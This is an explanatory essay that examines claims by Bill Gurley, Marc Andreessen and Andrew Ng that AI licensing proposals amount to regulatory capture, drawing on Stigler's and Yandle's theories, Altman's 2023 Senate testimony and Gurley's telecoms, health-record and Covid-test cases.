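# Bill Gurley, Marc Andreessen and Andrew Ng on regulatory capture in AI

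## Regulatory capture and the 2023 proposals to license AI

Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulator or rule comes to serve the industry it governs instead of the public. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the idea to artificial intelligence in a June 2023 essay. Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, did so in a conference talk that September, and Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded the Google Brain research group, did so in an interview that October. Each argued that strict AI rules would benefit the leading labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, by shutting out start-ups and open-source models. All three use "open-source" for a model whose trained weights anyone can download and run, though "open-weight" is the more exact term.

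Gurley, Andreessen and Ng had a particular proposal in mind. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate that it should consider AI licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before building or releasing certain models. Suspicion of this proposal rests on two older ideas from American economics, one explaining why an industry might want the government to regulate it and the other explaining why the public might go along.

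### Stigler's market for regulation

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He treated regulation as something industries buy and politicians sell. He rejected two views that economists had tended to assume, that governments regulate to protect the public and that politics is too messy to explain. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the paper, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but readers have associated him with it ever since.

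Stigler first set out to explain why industries so often ask the state for something other than cash. His example was the quota on oil imports, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been just as attractive to the industry, but refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer it drew into the business, while the quota kept the gains with existing firms.

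Stigler therefore hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938. The federal deposit insurer had used its powers to cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60 percent. In trucking, the number of licensed carriers kept falling even though freight grew and would-be carriers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates.

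Keeping out new firms does not always protect profits, because existing firms can still undercut each other. A trucking company, for example, could add trucks under the licence it already held. Industries that had won control of entry therefore often wanted a body with enforcement powers to protect their prices too. Stigler's example was the ban on paying interest on demand deposits, which spared banks from bidding for their customers' money. The AI argument uses only the part of the theory about entry, and Altman's proposal did not mention prices.

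Voters put up with this because it costs each of them little. The oil quota cost roughly 200 million Americans about $25 each per year. Few people would study import policy to save $25, and fewer would change their vote over it. The refiners gained enough from the quota to justify a serious campaign for it. A legislator who refused favours to ten large industries could expect all ten to back a more obliging successor, while the public would barely notice the savings.

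Organisation widens the gap between producers and consumers. Every firm in an industry benefits from a friendly law, even if it paid nothing towards the lobbying, so each is tempted to let the others pay. Stigler's answer was that a compact group of producers can overcome this problem more easily than a mass of consumers. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this answer to the economist Mancur Olson. Stigler presented the idea that more concentrated industries can put more resources into winning legislation only as a plausible conjecture.

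His statistical evidence was mixed. He found that in the early 1930s, weight limits on trucks were looser in states where farmers owned more trucks, where trucks competed less with the railroads, and where the roads were better. Those factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The evidence from his study of occupational licensing, a closer parallel to licensing AI, was weaker. More than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant, and Stigler conceded that the results were "not robust". A later ProMarket essay lists his most famous sentence as the leading example of how he "overclaims".

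Stigler also wrote in the paper that politics gave small firms more influence than they had in the market. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. His theory explains how an industry gains at the expense of outsiders, but it does not predict that the largest firms in the industry will always beat the smaller ones. Existing AI start-ups can lobby for an exemption, but those not yet founded cannot.

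### How a fixed cost favours the large firm

A rule can act as a barrier to entry, a cost or legal requirement that makes it harder for new firms to compete, without banning anyone. Suppose a licence costs every AI developer $5 million a year in tests, audits and lawyers, regardless of size. For an incumbent (a company already established in the market) with revenue of $10 billion, that would be 0.05 percent of revenue. A start-up with revenue of $4 million would owe more than it earns and would have to close.

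Suppose such start-ups would have taken $50 million a year from the incumbent's profits. The incumbent pays $5 million for its licence, keeps the $50 million, and ends up $45 million better off. It can truthfully complain about the expense and still favour the rule.

The example works only if the cost is fixed and both firms must pay it. The start-up would survive if the fee rose in proportion to revenue, or if the law exempted small developers, at least until it outgrew the exemption.

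Some regulations have favoured large firms over small ones. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, summarises two cases from Sam Peltzman, the economist who extended Stigler's theory. American drug regulators require companies to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and established firms can bear the expense far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. Peltzman did not conclude that such rules are bad. A rule can reduce competition and still improve health or safety on balance, so showing who profits from an AI rule does not settle whether the rule is worth having.

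### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's account doesn't explain how such rules win public support, since politicians rarely defend a rule by saying that it will enrich the incumbents. Bruce Yandle, an American economist, came across an explanation while working in government. From 1976 he reviewed proposed federal regulations. He expected companies to welcome his help in getting rid of expensive ones, but some of their representatives were afraid that he would succeed.

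Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) illustrates this with the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also supported the laws because they closed legal sellers one day a week. Regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer.

The bootleggers' interest was narrower than the Baptists'. Yandle observed in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that Baptists might also have backed a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, but bootleggers never would have, because they would have lost their customers. He advised looking at the details of a rule. Typical signs of a bootlegger are stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, "grandfather" clauses that excuse existing firms, and orders to use one particular technology. The 1977 Clean Air Act, for instance, required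 costly scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even one that burned clean coal. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern states celebrated along with most environmental groups.

None of this requires a conspiracy. Yandle described no meeting or bargain between the preachers and the bootleggers, and each group had sufficient reasons of its own. In his later account, bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on politics, which is ordinary lobbying.

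The model also doesn't imply that the Baptists are wrong. Sunday drinking may do harm no matter who profits from the ban. Yandle's own example is the northern spotted owl. In the early 1990s the US government restricted logging on millions of acres of federal forest to protect the bird, and timber prices rose sharply. The timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had its own land to cut, earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81 percent more than a year earlier, but those profits are not evidence about whether the owl needed the forest.

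The model is too easy to apply, because almost any safety rule will profit somebody. Yandle came close to admitting this weakness when he remarked that once people know the theory, they see bootleggers and Baptists everywhere. It can also be hard to sort people into the two roles. By 1999 Yandle was describing bootleggers who turned up "in Baptist costumes". The head of an AI company might sincerely fear the technology and also stand to gain from a rule against it, and the model can't be used to tell which motive explains their support for the rule.

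### What Altman asked the Senate for

On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held the first of a planned series of hearings on AI. The official record, the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that the hearing was friendlier than its later reputation suggests. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate before to plead for regulation.

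In his opening statement, Altman said only that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. His written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was looser still. In it he asked for "licensing or registration requirements", and registration could mean little more than telling the government that a model exists.

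Altman became firmer under questioning. Senator Lindsey Graham wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences, and Altman agreed. Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness for specific reforms. Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence. The agency would enforce safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts would audit the results.

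The effect of a licensing rule depends largely on the threshold at which a model needs a license. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do in 2023. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the threshold could be based on the computing power that goes into a model or on what the model can do. Computing power would be the easiest measure, but the threshold would have to change over time and might have to fall as algorithms improved. Altman preferred a threshold based on capabilities, and when Ossoff pressed him for examples, he gave the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create novel biological agents.

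Altman said that he did not want to stop open-source projects, individual researchers or new start-ups below the line, and that they could proceed "with a different framework". When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of a new agency, Altman said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". His critics would accuse him of exploiting this compliance-cost problem. Altman also said that small developers would still have to follow some rules, because a smaller model can also cause great harm.

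So the cruder version of the charge, that Altman asked the government to license every AI developer, is false. But his proposal could still protect incumbents, because his exemption depends on how capable a model is. A small company would lose it by catching up with the leaders, which is when incumbents have most to fear from that company. Licensing would also be a particular problem for open-source developers. An agency can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, so an agency that took its job seriously would have to be very cautious about letting anyone publish a powerful model.

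Two other exchanges are awkward for Altman. He told Senator Cory Booker that having only a few companies at the leading edge brought dangers but also benefits, since regulators would have fewer to watch. When Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to run the new system, Altman offered to send recommendations. A company suggesting its own regulators is a clear illustration of Stigler's theory. In his favor, Altman testified that he held no equity in OpenAI. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the industry, sat beside him and told the senators that Altman's fears were plainly sincere.

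The worry about capture came up at the hearing, months before Gurley or Ng took it up. Marcus called "regulatory capture" an obvious peril and described rules so heavy that "only the big players can do it". He still wanted an agency, with safety reviews like those for new drugs. Senator Josh Hawley, who was more pessimistic, said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to watch, and he suggested letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for risky *uses* of AI and told Graham that she did not think a new agency was needed, though she softened her position later in the hearing. IBM is a long-established technology company, so incumbents did not all want the same thing.

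Altman's position has since changed. In May 2025 he returned to the Senate for a hearing that Fortune (2025) described as all about winning the global AI race. He and other executives urged a hands-off approach, which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called a "notable shift in posture".

### The extinction statement

Two weeks after the 2023 hearing, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction risk here means the possibility of advanced AI leading to the death of all humans.

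The heads of three leading labs, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gave equal prominence to the scientists who signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. It also noted that no leaders from Meta had signed.

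The sentence does not mention a licence, agency or threshold. Anyone who reads it as lobbying for licensing has to connect it to Altman's testimony, and that connection is much stronger for some signatories than for others. Hinton and Bengio signed as university professors and had no AI company of their own that a licence could protect. Emad Mostaque signed as chief executive of Stability AI, a start-up best known for an image generator whose weights it had given away. Strict licensing could well have hurt his business.

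## How Andreessen and Ng say fear of AI leads to licensing

A week after the extinction statement appeared, Andreessen predicted in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI would improve almost everything people care about, and complained that a "moral panic" was driving demands for new laws. He told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

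Andreessen argued that the warnings about AI are mostly false and that some of the people who issue them profit from doing so. Either claim could be true without the other. Andreessen accepted this in principle, writing that it was not enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives".

### Who profits, according to Andreessen

Andreessen borrowed Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers but changed the setting from Sunday closing laws to national Prohibition in the 1920s. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and he expected them to pass a polygraph test. His bootleggers are unnamed chief executives who would make more money if regulation shielded them from start-ups and open-source competitors.

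In Andreessen's account, the Baptists raise the alarm, legislators respond, and the bootleggers get the law they wanted. He called the result a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". He used "cartel" loosely to mean a few approved sellers whom the law protects from newcomers, rather than firms that agree to limit competition among themselves, and he did not predict that the sellers would fix prices. He said the bootleggers win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive, but he said little about how a rule would keep newcomers out.

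Andreessen's precedent was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", Congress passed a law in their name, and the same banks are now much larger. This doesn't show that the law made them grow. Some of the growth came before it, as when JPMorgan Chase took over Washington Mutual during the 2008 financial crisis. Andreessen didn't mention the costs that Dodd-Frank imposed on small banks, which are better evidence for his view.

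Andreessen also suggested that some of the apparent Baptists were bootleggers. He first attributed this idea to "a cynic", who would suspect anyone receiving a salary or grant from a university, think tank, activist group or media outlet to spread alarm about AI. Later in the essay he made the claim himself, writing that AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers "are paid to be doomers".

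This stretches Yandle's term a long way. Yandle's bootleggers profited from the rule itself. A safety researcher may benefit from public concern about AI, but would not collect the profits of a licensing system. Nearly all experts are paid to study their subject, so the test would also disqualify most of them. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, followed the link Andreessen offered as evidence about universities. It led to a project by researchers already employed at Stanford, who had found many benefits in AI along with some causes for concern.

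### Andreessen's case against extinction risk

Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argued that evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, while AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. Since AI isn't alive, he said, it has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone.

The weak step in Andreessen's argument is from "not alive" to "no goals". A chess program isn't alive, but it works reliably towards checkmate and takes whatever pieces are in the way. Many people who worry about extinction have in mind a much more capable system that pursues a badly chosen goal without needing to hate anyone. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture investor, objected that Andreessen had mostly psychoanalysed his opponents instead of answering them. He did spend several paragraphs comparing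 them to an apocalyptic cult.

Andreessen made a better argument when he wrote that the people issuing warnings had offered no testable hypothesis and no way to tell when AI was getting dangerous. When Thompson asked him for a testable hypothesis of his own in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he answered by asking whether existing systems were seizing control of their computers. He said he would change his mind if an AI began building its own chip plants or hired a hitman to kill him.

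Those are real tests, but a dangerous AI would fail them only very late. A government deciding which systems to allow needs some warning before a system can build its own chip plants. The behaviour of chatbots in 2023 also could not show what far more capable systems would do.

Several AI pioneers had joined the warnings, but Andreessen told Thompson that their expertise did not carry over to politics and society. He compared them to nuclear physicists, who he said were very good at physics but "catastrophically bad at predicting societal impact". Thompson asked whether people could say the same of him, as the man who built Netscape. Andreessen agreed that he might be wrong and said he favoured going one step at a time. He was less modest in his essay, where he predicted that if AI replaced all human labour, the result would be a material utopia.

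### What Andreessen would do instead

Andreessen accepted one of the five risks in the essay, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He thought existing law mostly covered it, because hacking, bank theft and making bioweapons are already crimes. He also said governments should work with companies to use AI for defence, for example against cyberattacks and biological threats.

Andreessen wanted AI companies to compete. He said large companies should be free to build as fast as they can, but without legal protection from rivals. Start-ups should have the same freedom and get no government help, and open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. He thought the greatest risk was that China would come to dominate AI, so he wanted the American government to work with companies and scientists to make Western AI dominant everywhere, including inside China.

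Thompson asked whether giving models away was compatible with beating China. Andreessen replied that Chinese espionage was so good that Beijing probably received nightly updates from the American labs. If so, China would learn little from a model's published weights. He presented this as an assumption and gave no evidence about any particular lab. The argument also doesn't address the one risk he acknowledged, since ordinary criminals and terrorists have no spies inside the labs and could download the weights.

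### Ng's two bad ideas

Ng disputed extinction risk more cautiously. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, Ng (2023) described asking people who feared extinction how it might happen. Some imagined a malicious person using AI to make a bioweapon. Others thought an AI might wipe out humans inadvertently, as humans have wiped out other species. Ng found these answers vague, but wrote that he could not prove them wrong, any more than he could prove that radio signals from Earth will not lead aliens to come and destroy it.

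That letter came out on 25 October 2023. Five days later, the Australian Financial Review published an interview in which Ng described two bad ideas that were reinforcing each other. The first was that AI could make humans extinct, and the second was that burdensome licensing would make AI safer. People who believe the first want governments to do something drastic, and the second leads them to choose licensing. Ng said the result was "policy proposals that try to require licensing of AI", which "would crush innovation", as quoted by the games-industry site 80 Level.

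Ng told the newspaper that some large technology companies would prefer not to compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human ...". Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) also quoted him calling this fear "a weapon for lobbyists" who wanted laws that would damage the open-source community.

The most useful part of Ng's argument is that it separates the fear of extinction from support for licensing, because a person can hold either view without the other. Someone might take extinction seriously and still oppose licences, perhaps because a dangerous model could come from a country that doesn't require them. Others might think extinction far-fetched but want licences to stop models from helping people make biological weapons. Ng could therefore be wrong about extinction and right about licensing, but he would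 then need to show that licences fail to make AI safer, and his remarks were mostly about the burdens they would impose.

The newspaper wrote in its headline that Ng had accused big tech of "lying" about extinction, but the word seems to be the newspaper's. Neither Business Insider nor 80 Level quoted Ng using it, although VentureBeat put it in quotation marks when reporting his comments. Ng accused companies of spreading fear for commercial reasons, which they could do without lying if they believed what they said. In his letter five days earlier, he had written that many of the people who worried about extinction were sincere.

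### What Ng would regulate

Unlike Andreessen, Ng said plainly that AI needed some new rules. Best of AI's *Google Brain founder says big tech is lying about AI extinction danger* (2023), a summary of the interview, reports that he preferred thoughtful regulation to none, but thought none might be better than what many countries were planning. He wanted technology companies to be more transparent, and pointed to harm AI had already done, including self-driving car crashes and a stock market crash caused by an automated trading algorithm.

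The following month, in *Keep Open Source Free!*, Ng (2023) distinguished a technology from its applications and called for good rules for the applications. A foundation model, which other developers can build many products on, is a technology, while a medical device that uses the model to talk to patients is an application. He praised the European Union's draft AI Act for dealing with systems that sort job applications or predict crime, but objected to its reporting requirements for companies that build foundation models. In December, in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), he compared AI to electricity, which also has too many uses to list, and suggested basing rules on the application and on how many people it reaches.

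This would work well for a hospital or an employer, which a regulator can find and inspect. It would do much less about a person who downloads a model and misuses it in private, because there is no product to approve. Ng answered that the benefits of open models far outweigh such harms.

*Keep Open Source Free!* also contains some evidence that does not fit Ng's own theory. Ng reported that senior American officials tended to respond with "eye-rolls" when he raised extinction. They worried more about disinformation, and one faction wanted to restrict open source so that hostile countries could not use it. If Ng read them correctly, fear of extinction would not have led Washington to restrict open models in late 2023. He thought European officials took the risk of extinction more seriously.

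### Hinton's reply and the argument from motive

Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng on X the day after the interview appeared. He understood Ng to be alleging a conspiracy by big technology companies and offered himself as a counterexample. Business Insider quoted his post: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat."

Hinton later called the story of the honest scientist who had to leave Google "a myth", in an interview reported in Storyboard18's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks*. He said he left because he was 75 and could no longer program effectively, though leaving did let him talk about the risks more freely. That weakens the anecdote, but he still had no AI company to protect. He also thought the companies were playing the danger down, which is the opposite of Ng's complaint.

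Ng restated his case that day without addressing Hinton's example. He wrote in a newsletter, quoted by VentureBeat, that his "greatest fear for the future of AI" was that overhyped risks would help lobbyists win stifling regulations. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied directly to Hinton, saying that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open models. This argument is stronger than the one Hinton attacked, because it holds even if Hinton is a sincere Baptist. LeCun had an interest of his own, as Meta was giving away the weights of its models.

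None of these motives settles whether the warnings are true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI is extremely dangerous. An executive who profits from alarm might issue the same warning whether or not the danger is real, so hearing it should leave the estimate at 10 percent rather than lower it. Now suppose a scientist with nothing to gain would issue a warning 60 percent of the time if the danger were real and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. The scientist's warning should raise the estimate to 25 percent, whatever the executive's motives are.

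Ng and Andreessen could reply that most people have something to gain. In his October letter, Ng listed speaking fees for individuals, donations for non-profits and campaign contributions for legislators. Bengio now fits the list because he has launched LawZero, a non-profit that started with $30 million to develop safer AI, according to Fortune. But he signed the extinction statement long before that. If any income connected with AI counts as a motive, Ng and Andreessen have one too. Andreessen ended his essay by saying his firm was "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as it could. The students Ng described as frightened by talk of extinction were taking courses from a company in his AI Fund's portfolio.

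Ng came close to conceding the point a year later. *The Psychology of AI Doom* (Ng, 2024) gave a longer list of reasons to exaggerate AI's dangers, including that a company whose product could destroy the world must be worth a lot of money. Ng then wrote that any particular person's motives are "hard to guess" and that arguments about substance should carry the most weight.

The worry about capture doesn't depend on bad motives. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology, responding to the extinction statement, argued that the industry leaders who signed it had proposed rules that would "further cement their power". That claim is about what the rules would do, and one can check it by reading them.

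### Where Andreessen and Ng stand now

Andreessen's firm still promotes his 2023 position. In January 2026 it re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation about the essay, with a summary in which it calls fears of existential catastrophe "misplaced" and prefers open markets to regulation. In March the firm's AI page featured the essay next to its "Little Tech Agenda", which describes harmful government policies as the greatest threat to start-ups. Promoting an old essay is weaker evidence of Andreessen's current views than a new argument would be, but nothing here suggests he has changed his mind.

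Ng's position has shifted a little. In March, Ng (2026) wrote in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that he respected people who sincerely feared extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them. He thought the extinction argument had largely failed to persuade the public, and that campaigners were turning to arguments about jobs, children, warfare and the environment. He still accused big AI companies of calling AI dangerous in order to block open-source competitors. He supported both limits on harmful applications and a White House proposal to stop states from restricting AI development.

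In June he made a larger concession. Discussing a White House executive order on the most advanced models, Ng (2026) wrote in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* that this time, unlike in earlier scares, "there is actually a legitimate risk". But he warned that a real danger would give lobbyists a more powerful tool, and said that governments that doubted their ability to strike a balance should slow down.

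That same month, the US Commerce Department began to require a different kind of licence from the one Altman had proposed: an export licence before any foreign national could use Anthropic's two strongest models. Anthropic switched one of them off for everyone. Ng criticised the government's use of its power, and accused Anthropic of having used safety arguments to hinder competitors. The models were available again by early July, but Fortune (2026) reported that many more American businesses were now talking about open-source models. The licence requirement had hurt a leading lab and helped the competitors that Ng wanted to protect.

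Anthropic's Dario Amodei said later in July that he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Ng repeated his accusation in an interview that The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026) summarised in August, saying that a "handful" of large labs were still spreading fear to shape regulation.

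## Gurley's argument from telecoms, health records and Covid tests

Gurley argued that regulation had gone wrong in other industries and would go wrong in AI for the same reasons. He spent little time on whether AI is dangerous. He made the case in September 2023 at the All-In Summit, a Los Angeles conference tied to a technology podcast. His talk was called "2,851 Miles", after the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington. *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023) describes him getting the audience to shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!"

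Gurley said he had ignored Washington for as long as he could. When he finally needed to meet a congressman, he learned that 10 to 12 people would each have to write a $5,000 cheque, according to TubeGraph, a site with machine-written summaries of the talk. Spouses could pay without attending. He then quoted Stigler and discussed several cases.

### City Wi-Fi in Pennsylvania

Benchmark had invested in Tropos Networks, which made Wi-Fi equipment that could cover a whole city by passing signals from one unit to the next. Gurley said hundreds of mayors wanted to use it to offer free Wi-Fi downtown. But when Philadelphia planned a network, Verizon and Comcast sent lobbyists to the Pennsylvania legislature to push for bills that would protect the two companies. Other states followed, and in TubeGraph's summary, Gurley says more than 22 had outlawed municipal broadband within two years.

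"Outlawed" is too strong a word for Pennsylvania's 2004 law, which stopped a town from charging for broadband unless it had first asked the local phone company to provide the service and the company had not agreed. The law didn't stop the Philadelphia project at the centre of Gurley's story, because Verizon waived its right under the bill before the governor signed it. The internet provider EarthLink built most of the city's network, using Tropos equipment, but pulled out in 2008 after too few people subscribed.

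The case still supports Gurley's argument for the other towns in the state, which had no waiver. A law that lets a phone company step in ahead of a competing network is a clear example of an incumbent controlling entry. The case is also the only one of his main examples in which he describes the incumbents' own lobbyists pushing the bill.

### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

Congress passed the 1996 Act to increase competition and speed up new technology. Gurley said it did the opposite. According to TubeGraph's summary, he said the four largest telecoms companies had 48 percent of the market in 1996 and 85 percent a few years later. He also said telecoms equipment's share of all venture capital fell from 15 percent to less than 1 percent within ten years. The summary doesn't define the market used for the 48 and 85 percent figures, which makes them hard to check.

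The Act added some rules and removed others. It made local phone companies connect newcomers to their networks and lease parts of them to those newcomers. It also overrode state laws that protected local monopolies and raised the limits on how many radio stations one company could own. The antitrust laws still applied to mergers between phone companies, but regulators approved one after another. The break-up of AT&T in 1984 had created seven regional phone companies, and by the end of 2000 there were four.

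Much of the concentration therefore came from mergers that the government could have blocked. The regional companies also spent years in court fighting the rule that made them lease their networks, which suggests that they did not think it helped them. Newcomers needed that rule because few of them could afford to run a second wire to every house. Gurley's slogan does not account for regulation that makes incumbents share with their competitors.

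The fall in investment is weak evidence too. Investors invested heavily in telecoms in the four years after the Act and stopped when the dot-com bubble burst. Many of the new phone companies failed, WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, and the firms that sold equipment to these companies lost their customers. Gurley's figure is a share of all venture capital, so it allows for the general slump after the crash. But telecoms fell harder than most other industries, so comparing two percentages ten years apart cannot separate the effect of the law from that of the crash.

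Gurley also cited a 1999 Morgan Stanley study, which found that landmark regulation tends to improve returns for the largest companies in an industry. This fits his argument, but a law can also raise returns by lifting restrictions, as parts of the 1996 Act did. He added that Americans had almost stopped founding banks after Dodd-Frank. TubeGraph dates that decline from 2009, the year before Dodd-Frank passed, when a financial crisis and very low interest rates were already making a new bank a poor investment.

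### Electronic health records

Gurley gave the health-records case a 10 in what he called the "Olympic regulatory capture competition". The HITECH Act, part of the 2009 stimulus law, paid doctors to switch from paper to electronic records. Summify's *All-In Summit*, another machine-written summary, gives the payment as $44,000 per doctor. That was the most a doctor could get over five years from Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. To get it, doctors had to show "meaningful use" of software with a set of federally required features.

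Gurley suspected that the list came from Epic Systems, the largest seller of such software. Epic's chief executive, Judith Faulkner, was an Obama donor and sat on a federal committee that advised on health technology. Gurley was speculating when he linked her seat to the list. Congress had reserved one place on the committee for a technology vendor, and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, chose her to fill it.

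He also said that the Justice Department had punished Epic's smaller competitors for lacking the required features, and he presented the penalties as a barrier to start-ups. TubeGraph gives two of the penalties as $57 million and $145 million, which match settlements with Greenway Health in 2019 and Practice Fusion in 2020. But prosecutors had accused both companies of fraud, saying they deceived the body that certified their software. Practice Fusion also admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker in return for on-screen alerts that encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids.

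His point about features is better, and it holds even if Epic had no hand in the list and no official was corrupt. A software start-up usually begins with a cheap product that does a few things well, and adds the rest later. Under the HITECH Act, a doctor who bought a product without all the listed features would give up as much as $44,000. The start-up would therefore have to build them all before it made its first sale, which Gurley compared to running into a "brick wall".

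### Covid tests

Rapid antigen tests, which detect the virus from a nasal swab in about 15 minutes, rely on a simple technology that Gurley dated to 1943. Germany evaluated tests from 122 vendors and validated 96 of them, and shoppers there could buy five for €3.75. In the United States, three companies supplied the market: Abbott, Quidel and Becton Dickinson. Gurley pointed out that Timothy Stenzel, who ran the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) office that approved the tests, had once worked for Abbott.

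According to Summify, Gurley said that American pharmacies charged $23.99 for seven tests, or $3.43 each. But Abbott's *Rapid COVID Tests Important Tool for Recovery* and Axios' *Rapid at-home COVID tests become available over the counter* (2021) both show that the pack held two tests, so each cost about $12. British pharmacies charged about $1.60 per test at the time of the talk. The gap was therefore larger than the sixfold difference TubeGraph reports, although the $23.99 price dates from 2021 and may have changed by the time of the talk.

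ProPublica's *Here's Why Rapid COVID Tests Are So Expensive and Hard to Find*, an investigation from autumn 2021, supports much of what Gurley said. The European Union had authorised 39 self-administered antigen tests and the United States 12. Abbott had about 75 percent of American retail sales and charged several times its European price for the same tests. Its chief executive told investors that he expected to cut the price to keep Abbott's market share, but only if competition made it necessary. Stenzel had worked for Quidel as well as Abbott, and Quidel decided to develop a Covid test after he phoned its chief executive.

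Several facts in the same investigation make capture a less likely explanation. Stenzel owned no shares in either company, denied any improper conduct, and noted that his office had issued recalls to both for problems with other Covid tests. The FDA also turned away Roche, one of the largest drug companies in the world, because it had run some of its trials in Europe. The agency also had a reason to be strict, because early in the pandemic it had let antibody tests onto the market with hardly any review, and dozens of them proved inaccurate.

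European governments also spent far more on tests. Germany bought 800 million rapid tests and 200 million home tests for its free programme, which gave manufacturers a reason to produce them in bulk. The FDA blamed the American shortage on the lack of similar funding. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Improving the FDA*, which is critical of the agency, concluded that the slow approvals had no single cause.

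An FDA scientist who left the agency in frustration told ProPublica that his superiors were "neither denying the bad ones or approving the good ones". One small company, WHPM, spent $1 million on a test with the agency's encouragement, but the FDA stopped reviewing it because of deficiencies in the application. Officials this slow and cautious can protect an incumbent without meaning to. That is a more serious problem for an AI licensing agency than corruption, because appointing honest people would not solve it.

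### From the cases to AI

Gurley then showed the audience a *New York Times* article about Altman's Senate testimony. "He wants regulation, too," Gurley said. By TubeGraph's account, Gurley thought Altman's proposed agency was an existential threat to Silicon Valley. He argued that AI is at the cutting edge of all software, so an agency that controlled AI would end up running the software industry. He thought the industry would then resemble drug-making or defence, and he worried that officials would dictate what software must do, as they had with health records.

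The Covid case is the closer match for licensing, since the FDA had to approve every test, even the simplest, before anyone could sell it. But Altman wanted licences only for models above a threshold. Gurley's argument works if that threshold is low or falls over time. If it stays high, most software start-ups would never deal with the licensing agency.

Gurley said that the incumbents meeting with the government were spreading "a negative open-source message", and doing so "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat". He called Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released that summer, "super interesting".

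Mollman also cited a March 2023 interview with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever called open-sourcing powerful AI "a bad idea" because of the harm people could do with it, but he also said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". The interview is good evidence that competition influenced OpenAI's decision to keep its own models closed, but weaker evidence that OpenAI wanted the law to stop other companies from open-sourcing theirs. Altman had told the Senate that he didn't want to slow down open-source projects.

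A reader of the newsletter Not Boring objected that Gurley had picked a few egregious cases and used them to condemn everything Washington does. The criticism is fair, because he included no regulation that worked. His cases show that rules can protect incumbents, but they are little evidence of how often this happens.

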